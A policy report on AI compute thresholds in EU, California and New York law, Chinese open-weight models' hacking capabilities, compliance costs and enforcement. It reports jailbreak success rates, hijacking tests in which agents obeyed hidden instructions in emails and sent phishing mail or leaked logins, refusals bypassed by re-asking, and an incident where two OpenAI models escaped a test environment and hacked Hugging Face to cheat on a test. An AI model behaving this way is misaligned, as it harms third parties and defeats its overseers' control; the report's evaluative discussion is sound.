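General ability matters less under these laws than the ability to cause severe harm. The best evidence about that ability concerns hacking. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute found that the two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to 10 months, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

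One of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI reached the same result for GLM-5.2 with different tests.

The other kind was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never been at the frontier in hacking. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lags may be slightly shorter.

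In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated cyberattack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be much harder to attack successfully.

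K3 was weaker at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. ExploitBench tests this on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent, both well below the leading American models. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and the two Chinese models for none.

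Private testers saw a similar pattern. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, because it kept track of the attack and recovered from failed approaches. But in vulnerability research, K3 did not turn its findings into a confirmed security breach.

There is less evidence on biology. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. This shows that a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP can have knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But R1's score doesn't show that it could help someone carry out an attack, and the model dates from January 2025. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

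### Resistance to misuse

A capable model is more dangerous if it helps anyone who asks. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. It tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its refusal training. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, the May 2025 version of R1, answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

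CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, although CAISI's software found new attacks that worked on it sooner than on American models. It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused to develop working exploits when CAISI stated no malicious purpose.

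Other Chinese models were no more restrictive about hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint British and American tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but UK AISI got around this by asking again.

These comparisons partly measure the effect of filters that companies add to their models. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek may use in their own services. Since anyone can download the Chinese models, this fairly represents what a criminal would face, but it is a less fair test of how carefully each company trained its model.

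Even good refusal training offers limited protection in an open-weight model, because a user can remove it by altering the parameters. Users have no reason to remove resistance to hijacking, however, because it protects them from third parties.

Chinese developers have recently taken more precautions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). This should be harder for users to undo than training the model to refuse, though fine-tuning might restore some of the ability.

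### What a fixed threshold misses

Developers need less compute over time to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold can cover the first model with that ability but miss later ones. This has already happened with the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it above the threshold, and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 137 but falls below the threshold because it used a sixth of the compute. The updated DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet just three months later, with about an eighth of the compute.

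This is arguably the intended design. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model that has fallen behind the frontier should lose that status. New dangers tend to appear first in the strongest models, and duties to test these models and report incidents are most useful when nobody yet knows what they can do. By the time a model trained with less compute catches up, governments and companies have had some months to study the new ability and prepare. UK AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as this kind of preparation time.

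The opposing view is that an ability is still harmful when a later developer reaches it with less compute. California's law defines catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm, not by how close a model is to the frontier. The later model may even be more dangerous. If its weights are open, the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. It may also be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro.

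Exempting followers makes sense for duties meant to discover unknown risks, because much of what testers learn from the first model applies to the next. It makes less sense for duties meant to control known dangers, such as protecting against misuse. The lag before followers catch up also helps only if defenders use it to prepare, and in hacking it has shrunk to between four and seven months.

The effect applies to developers of any nationality. A fixed threshold also misses American models that reached existing abilities later, such as gpt-oss and o4-mini, and would cover a Chinese company that reached a new ability first with a very large training run. Chinese developers benefit more at present because they more often match abilities that others reached first.

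California's threshold often misses the first model to reach a capability, as well as the Chinese model that later matches it. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 in hacking, but Opus 4.6 is itself probably below 10^26 FLOP. Mythos Preview is a better test because it is probably above the threshold. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since testing began, and these jumps led to international warnings. If scaling01's projections hold, an open-weight Chinese model will match Mythos Preview's general capability between late December 2026 and March 2027. A model of Kimi K3's size could reach that level with far less than 10^26 FLOP and so remain outside California's definition of a frontier model, although it would probably be above the European threshold.

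## What do the thresholds cost an American developer?

OpenAI made the best-known version of the complaint in an August 2025 public letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), argued that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey American state laws and "will benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards." Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had slowed California's aerospace industry.

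In the letter, Lehane complained about duplicate rules and proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. He did not mention training compute. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, volunteering for the regime with the lower threshold.

The paperwork is cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. Published estimates of the burden range from a few hundred hours of staff time a year to about €1.4 million per model, while a training run at the American threshold costs roughly $140 million. Delays could cost much more. The burden is heavier for a start-up near the European threshold, because the EU's rules apply regardless of revenue.

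### Objections to regulation and objections to compute

Many critics would object to a frontier AI law whatever its trigger. In the R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), eight trade groups and think tanks asked New York's legislature to reject the bill. They opposed independent audits, a possible requirement to get approval before release, and liability for what other people do with a model. They didn't mention China or object to using compute to decide which models the law covers, although they disliked a plan to base fines on a company's compute spending.

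CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued in a separate letter that AI developers should not be liable when someone else modifies their model and it causes harm, just as an engine maker is not to blame if a mechanic modifies a car's engine and it explodes. Both letters were about the RAISE Act before its amendment.

In 2025, a witness told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that DeepSeek's R1 was evidence of rapid foreign progress, and warned that the United States could lose its lead through "unnecessary and burdensome compliance". The witness was making a general case against regulation.

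The AI Alliance (2025), which represents some open-source developers, objected to the compute threshold itself in its statement against the RAISE Act. It called the number of operations "a bad proxy for actual risk" and argued that the bill was obsolete before the vote because small, efficient models already competed with the largest ones.

Newsom made a similar point in 2024, before DeepSeek-V3 came out, when he vetoed SB 1047. That stricter California bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he warned that focusing on the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

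Some critics of compute thresholds want more protection from AI. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger might not be better* says DeepSeek exposed flaws in the thresholds, but its main example is an automated system that needed little computation and wrongly flagged people from minorities and low-income families. The system's errors led to harm that included unjust debt collection and family separations.

The European Commission accepts part of the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, while many other models were probably above the threshold. He said the EU should adjust the threshold over time and add measures of capability. Before the duties began in August 2025, some in industry had asked the EU to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP.

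In California, the main business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet) cited DeepSeek in a letter arguing against the revenue test. They said small companies can build models as risky as those of large ones, so the test misses some of the danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the letter in September 2025. Newsom's expert working group had also cited DeepSeek as a reason for caution about thresholds based on a company's size.

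That is an argument for covering more developers, which is hard to reconcile with some of the other complaints. If a small company can be as dangerous as DeepSeek's critics suggest, its size is a poor reason to exempt it. Yet CCIA had also signed the New York letter, which warned that rules applying before a model's release would hurt "upstart" developers most, and OpenAI asked California to exempt small developers.

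### Staff and money

Most published estimates come from people who have taken a position on regulation, and each has serious weaknesses. None of the estimates in the table covers SB 53 itself.

| Estimate by | Rule | Cost | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Future Society, 2023 | European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, model at 10^25 FLOP | About €1.0 million per model | Salaries, interviews and costs in other industries |
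| The Future Society, 2023 | Same draft, model at 10^26 FLOP | About €1.4 million per model | Same |
| Rinehart, 2025 | RAISE Act, early version | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Answers from chatbots |
| US Commerce Department | Proposed federal reporting rule | About 333 hours a year per company | Official estimate of 5,000 hours, divided among 15 companies |
| Peko Wan, a technology executive | Same federal rule | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | Personal estimate |

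The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed cost calculation. It assumes that a developer hires five extra people to test each model internally: three operations and legal staff at €200,000 a year each and two researchers at about €425,000 each. They work for three months on a model at 10^24 FLOP and a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^25 FLOP, the internal testing costs about €483,000. An outside evaluation adds €138,000, and technical documentation and quality management add €360,000.

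The Future Society concludes that compliance would take 0.42 percent of the total investment in a model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 0.07 percent at the American threshold of 10^26. These percentages are low partly because the total includes the price of buying all the chips, which a developer can use again. Compliance costs about 8 percent of the price of renting H100s for the final training run alone at 10^25 FLOP, and about 1 percent at 10^26. If the final run accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of all spending on research and development compute, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest, compliance at 10^25 FLOP is roughly 1 to 2 percent of that spending.

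The calculation makes generous assumptions about staff, using San Francisco salaries and allowing for a model that fails its first outside evaluation. But it is based on Parliament's 2023 draft, which The Future Society considered the strictest of the proposals, and it leaves out the cost of protecting a model against theft. The Future Society was also campaigning for stricter rules when it published the figures.

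In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025), a critic of the RAISE bill, asked several chatbots to read it and estimate the work involved in complying. Their estimates for the first year come to roughly one full-time employee's work, based on a version of the bill that still required independent audits. If outside lawyers did all the work at an assumed $1,000 an hour, the highest estimate would cost $2.8 million, or 2 percent of the price of renting the compute for a training run at 10^26 FLOP.

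The federal rule would have required quarterly reports from companies with very large models or computing clusters. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) describes how three business groups told the Commerce Department that its estimate of the hours this would take was much too low. The higher dollar figure comes from Peko Wan, whose company handles cryptocurrency payments. Official estimates of this kind are unreliable. A review by the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

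There is even less information about the cost of complying with the final European rules. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code of Practice mentions only "significant investment of time and resources". Germany's statistical office estimated costs of about $600,000 upfront and $100,000 a year, but that estimate is for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to different requirements from general-purpose models.

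Even if these figures were several times too low, compliance would still cost the largest developers little compared with training. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that current frontier training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. At H100 rental prices, the run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP that Nesov expects from Anthropic would cost about $2 billion.

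Training a model at a fixed compute threshold is getting cheaper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for training GPT-4, or almost $20 million per 10^25 FLOP. That much compute now costs about $14 million on rented H100s. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still put the cost in the tens of millions of euros. Compliance staff have not become cheaper in the same way, so the duties take a growing share of the budget of a developer that only just crosses the threshold.

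### What developers already did

Much of SB 53 requires large developers to keep doing what they were already doing voluntarily. Anthropic supported the bill and told the Assembly committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. Developers can use such a report, usually called a system card or model card, as the transparency report that the law requires.

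The new duties are mostly about deadlines and accountability. A large developer must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It must also let employees report dangers anonymously and send monthly updates to anyone who does. It can remove trade secrets from published documents, but must explain each kind of redaction and keep the full text for five years.

Most of the business groups' remaining complaints were about these additions. The groups called quarterly reports unnecessary and wanted more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. They also objected to a fine of up to $1 million for "a possible paperwork error", and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before the state could impose one. A large developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be at most 0.2 percent of that, and the embarrassment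 of breaking a published promise may matter more.

Anthropic also argued that the law would help careful companies, because without it developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with competitors. But a legal minimum protects a company only from rivals that have to meet it too, so this benefit depends on whether the law can bind Chinese developers.

Good safety practice may also help a company sell its models. A business that lets an AI agent read its email has reason to prefer one that resists hidden instructions, and in 2025 CAISI found large differences between American and Chinese models in how well they do this. Newsom's working group thought verified disclosure could reduce a developer's legal liability. Both benefits are plausible, but nobody has shown that they cover the cost of compliance.

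### Inconsistent rules

New York has since adopted California's definitions, which removed much of the inconsistency Lehane complained about. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the remaining differences, including New York's exemption for universities and California's protections for whistleblowers.

New York and California still set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and the European code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death caused by a model. A company subject to all three sets of rules can prepare for the shortest deadline, but it must decide which definitions an incident meets and report to several authorities.

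OpenAI wanted California to recognize both federal rules and the European code. California adopted a narrower version that covers only federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may accept them in place of the state's own if they are at least as strict. The Assembly committee thought this could lead to a national system of incident reports.

### Delay

A delayed release could hurt a developer more than the salaries for extra testing. The Future Society assumes four months of extra testing at 10^25 FLOP, which would cost less than half a million euros in salaries. But if a company had to hold back a finished model for those four months, it would lose between half and all of the American lead, which recent estimates put at four to eight months.

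SB 53 doesn't require a developer to wait before releasing a model. The developer may publish its transparency report on the day of release, and the law gives the state no power to approve or block the release. The company can also test early versions while still training the final one. The European rules require more, because a developer has to reduce the risks it finds as well as report them. Even so, the delay depends on how much of the testing the company would have done anyway.

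Two prominent delays in 2026 followed companies' own decisions about safety. Anthropic postponed its next large training run. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after finding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said its new safeguards for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of compute.

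A voluntary delay can become a legal requirement, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published. If that framework calls for a pause when a model reaches a certain level of risk, the company must pause or risk a fine. But the company could have written a weaker framework, so a company worried about fines has some reason to promise less.

### OpenAI's change of position

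In August 2026, a year after Lehane's letter, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It wanted developers to monitor new models, during both training and testing, for serious incidents such as a model breaking into a computer system or reading confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

The request came a month after OpenAI discovered that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal test. Publicly supporting stricter rules could help OpenAI reassure regulators and investors after the incident.

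Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could also protect OpenAI from competition. Large companies already have the staff and systems to meet such requirements, while newer ones would have to add them. Kimura still thought the extra rules might be necessary.

OpenAI had made the same point about small companies when it published Lehane's letter in 2025: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (OpenAI, 2025). But SB 53's revenue test already exempts such teams from the heavy duties. Adding to those duties would raise costs for Google, Anthropic and xAI, but it would protect OpenAI from start-ups only if the legislature also lowered the revenue threshold or applied the new rules to all frontier developers.

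OpenAI's new position is hard to reconcile with the idea that state safety rules give China a serious advantage. The company could reply that it always objected to inconsistent rules rather than strict ones. Either way, a developer that asks for more requirements probably doesn't regard the current ones as a major handicap. Lawfare responds more cautiously to the claim that domestic regulation is unilateral disarmament. It accepts that heavy-handed rules can protect established companies and slow a fast-moving field, but disputes that China's developers face no restrictions of their own.

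### Start-ups and open-weight developers

Under the California and New York laws, crossing the threshold places little burden on a start-up. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training at 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million, compared with the rental figure of $140 million. A company that raised that much from investors but had little revenue would have only the laws' lighter duties.

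The California committee added the revenue test in July 2025 to spare start-ups. It took the original figure, $100 million, from a proposal by Anthropic. The investment firm a16z also argues for a revenue test in *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds*. The American Innovators Network, in its industry campaign *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, complained that the early RAISE bill would treat start-ups like large companies because its $100 million limit on training costs applied over a model's entire life. The final act uses California's revenue test instead.

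Compute thresholds also exempt developers whose models fall below them. For this reason, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. An American start-up that trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 would be exempt from the duties, as DeepSeek was.

EU law is harder on small developers. A start-up that spends $14 million renting chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP has the same special duties as Google if it offers the model in Europe. By The Future Society's figures, compliance would add about €1 million to its costs. A company with little revenue can be fined up to €15 million, which is more than the start-up spent renting the chips.

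Small American developers whose next model would take about 10^25 FLOP have the most to lose. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and renting that much compute would cost a start-up about $7 million. A start-up that trained a model with that much compute and then doubled its training compute every year, as DeepSeek has roughly done, would reach the European threshold in about a year.

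The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. An open-weight developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP may therefore take on those duties and the systemic-risk duties at the same time.

The AI Alliance warned that the RAISE Act could amount to a ban on releasing large open models in New York, which would hurt start-ups that build on them. If American developers stopped publishing their strongest models, those start-ups might turn to Chinese ones. This is perhaps the most direct way a safety law could help China's developers. But the warning was mainly about making developers responsible for what other people do with their models, and it addressed a version of the bill that New York has since amended.

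Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly avoid the European duties, which apply to them only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that much compute would cost about $4.7 million in chip rental, far more than a typical start-up spends on fine-tuning.

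## Can these laws bind a Chinese developer?

The European, Californian and New York laws contain no exemption for foreign companies, so in principle a Chinese developer above the threshold has the same duties as an American one of the same size. The European Commission has the strongest powers, since it can fine the developer or order the model off the European market. These penalties are a serious threat to Alibaba and ByteDance, which earn a lot of money abroad, but a weaker one to DeepSeek. No regulator can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

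So far, the question matters in practice only in Europe. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are probably both above 10^25 FLOP, but no Chinese model with a published figure is above 10^26.

### A Chinese model above the European threshold

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The European Commission counts offering a model through downloads, cloud services, apps or APIs (connections through which other programs use the model) as placing it on the market. Even if a developer releases a model only outside the EU, the model counts as placed on the EU market once another company builds it into a product sold there, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

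If V4-Pro's legal total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold, and explain how it had estimated the compute. It could then contest the classification by arguing that V4-Pro does not match the most advanced models. CAISI's finding that the model was eight months behind would support that argument, but DeepSeek's own published results would weaken it, because they show V4-Pro matching American models only two months older. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

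DeepSeek would also need an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that deals with regulators on its behalf. Article 54 of the Act requires non-EU developers to appoint one in writing before they place a model on the market. The representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and cooperate with the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Under the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a representative with reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

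Developers of free and open-source models don't need a representative in the EU unless the model poses systemic risk. For an open-weight developer, the 10^25 threshold can therefore determine whether the AI Office has anyone in Europe to contact.

Even below the threshold, the open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model and the developer does not monetise it. Charging for hosted access can count as monetisation, but offering optional paid services alongside a free model does not. DeepSeek gives away its models' parameters and sells access to its own servers, so it could argue that it qualifies.

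### Why "exempt" is the wrong word

Models such as DeepSeek-V3 are exempt only from the systemic-risk duties in the European rules. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 took 33 times that much. Its developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, even if the model is open-source. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

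Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This extension applies equally to Chinese and American models. It covers DeepSeek-V3 and the original R1, but not V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which came out too late.

The California and New York laws exclude models below 10^26 FLOP, regardless of who made them. The critics' complaint combines two separate problems, that Chinese models often fall below the thresholds and that Chinese companies are hard to punish if they ignore the rules.

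### How the Commission could enforce the Act

The European Commission says it prefers to hold technical discussions with developers before using its formal powers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that these powers include recalling a model and fining a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access. The Commission could test V4-Pro without DeepSeek's help, since anyone can download the model.

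Collecting a fine is harder. Alibaba had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, so the maximum fine, 3 percent of revenue, would be around $4 billion. Alibaba also has a European business to protect, as does ByteDance with TikTok. When Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 for sending Europeans' data to China, TikTok challenged the decision in court.

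DeepSeek has less to lose in Europe. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes an "unprecedented wave of regulatory scrutiny" after R1's release. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download R1's parameters. The case fell under privacy law, which has no compute threshold.

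### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has not announced any action against a Chinese developer under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules. In August 2026 it sent its first formal requests, asking some developers of the most advanced models about security and more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen would not name the recipients. She said some developers did not receive a security request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

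Chinese companies may well have received these requests. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that the office now expects developers to have appointed a representative and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, does not list Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot or Z.ai as signatories. Signing is voluntary, and Meta is not listed either. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and the Future of Life Institute expects the AI Office to examine them more closely.

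Most of the public pressure has been on American companies. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The focus on American companies may reflect where the known incidents happened rather than any leniency toward China.

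The Commission also has few people to enforce the AI Act. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

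### California and New York

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, regardless of where it is based, but doesn't specify what connection to California the developer must have. New York's rule is a little clearer because it requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement if it develops or operates a frontier model in the state.

The US Constitution also limits which foreign companies can be sued in either state. The company must generally have directed some activity at the state, and the case must relate to that activity. A Chinese developer that sold subscriptions to Californians would probably meet this test. One that only uploaded a model to a public website would have a better defence, although in 2025 a federal appeals court made it easier to sue online businesses in California over their dealings with people there.

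Even if California won a case, it might achieve little. Chinese courts are very unlikely to enforce a fine from an American state, so California would need to collect from money or property the company holds in the United States.

The heaviest duties apply only if the developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The available revenue figures are older than the ones a court would use, so the last column is tentative.

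| Developer | Approximate annual revenue | Above $500 million? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | $155 billion (2024, press reports) | Yes |
| Alibaba | $137 billion (year to March 2025) | Yes |
| Baidu | $18 billion (2024) | Yes |
| Z.ai | $43 million (2024) | No |
| MiniMax | $31 million (2024) | No |
| Moonshot | Not published | Probably not |
| DeepSeek | Not published | Unclear, because of its affiliate |

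Z.ai would have needed almost twelve times its 2024 revenue to meet the revenue test. The start-ups have grown quickly since then, so this could change.

In early 2025, DeepSeek calculated that its service would bring in about $562,000 a day, or roughly $205 million a year, if every user paid full price for R1. It said its real revenue was much lower. But SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliates, which include companies under common control. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, which reportedly manages around $10 billion. If the fund charges 1 percent of assets and 20 percent of gains, it would bring in more than $500 million in a year with returns above 20 percent. DeepSeek could therefore be a *large* frontier developer under the law if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

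ByteDance is the Chinese company most likely to meet both tests. It takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine per violation, in less than four minutes, so losing access to American customers would probably worry it more than a fine. If Moonshot crossed the compute threshold, it would probably have only the lighter duties and no risk of a fine, as would an American start-up of its size.

### When someone else hosts the model

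If DeepSeek published a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and ignored SB 53 and the RAISE Act, an American cloud company could download the model and sell access to it. The cloud company would not have trained a frontier model, so neither law would require it to publish a safety framework or report incidents. Its customers could use the model even if nobody had met the laws' requirements.

A company that fine-tunes the model is harder to classify. The modified model's total compute includes the original training, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. On the most natural reading, a company that adds 1 percent to DeepSeek's compute does not become a frontier developer.

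Other laws may still apply to the American company. Under California's AB 2013, for example, a company that substantially modifies a generative AI system and offers it to the public must publish information about the training data. From January 2027, AB 853 prohibits websites that offer generative models for download from knowingly offering one that fails to put legally required hidden labels in its images, video or audio. Neither duty depends on training compute or the original developer's nationality, but neither addresses catastrophic risk.

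The European rules usually leave the main duties with the original developer. Uploading a model to a repository such as Hugging Face doesn't make the repository its provider. A company that builds the model into a product has the duties of a *system* provider. Since August 2026, these duties can include the Act's transparency rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

However, the Future of Life Institute explains that a company becomes a model's provider if it builds the model into a product in the EU and the original developer has explicitly excluded use there. Tencent has excluded the EU in licences for some of its Hunyuan models, and Meta has done something similar for some Llama models. With such a licence, a Chinese developer could pass the systemic-risk duties to its European or American customers. They might be much easier to fine, but they would know far less about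 how the developer trained the model.

A company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For V4-Pro, that limit would be about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what it took to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Most companies that adapt Chinese models will use far less. If the original model poses systemic risk, a company that exceeds the limit must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

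### What China requires before a release

China requires more than California does before a company launches a chatbot to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies register their chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and the regulator can delay a launch, a power California does not have.

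A 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", including content that undermines state power or national unity. The others include discrimination, business secrets, privacy and unreliable answers. The company must check at least 4,000 samples of its training data and find at least 96 percent acceptable. It must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of questions from a forbidden list and no more than 5 percent from a permitted list. China replaced this document with a national standard in November 2025. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

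Very little of this concerns catastrophic risk. The 2024 standard told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or for biological or chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these dangers. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail but isn't binding. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were among 17 companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

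The rules also do little to control open-weight releases abroad, because the interim measures apply only to models that companies offer to the public in China. A developer can meet part of the content standard with filters in its own app, but people who download the model don't get those filters.

*US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. If China restricted the publication of its strongest models, it could limit their spread abroad more effectively than any of the three Western laws. China might do this to keep its technology from rivals rather than for safety.

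### American measures without a compute threshold

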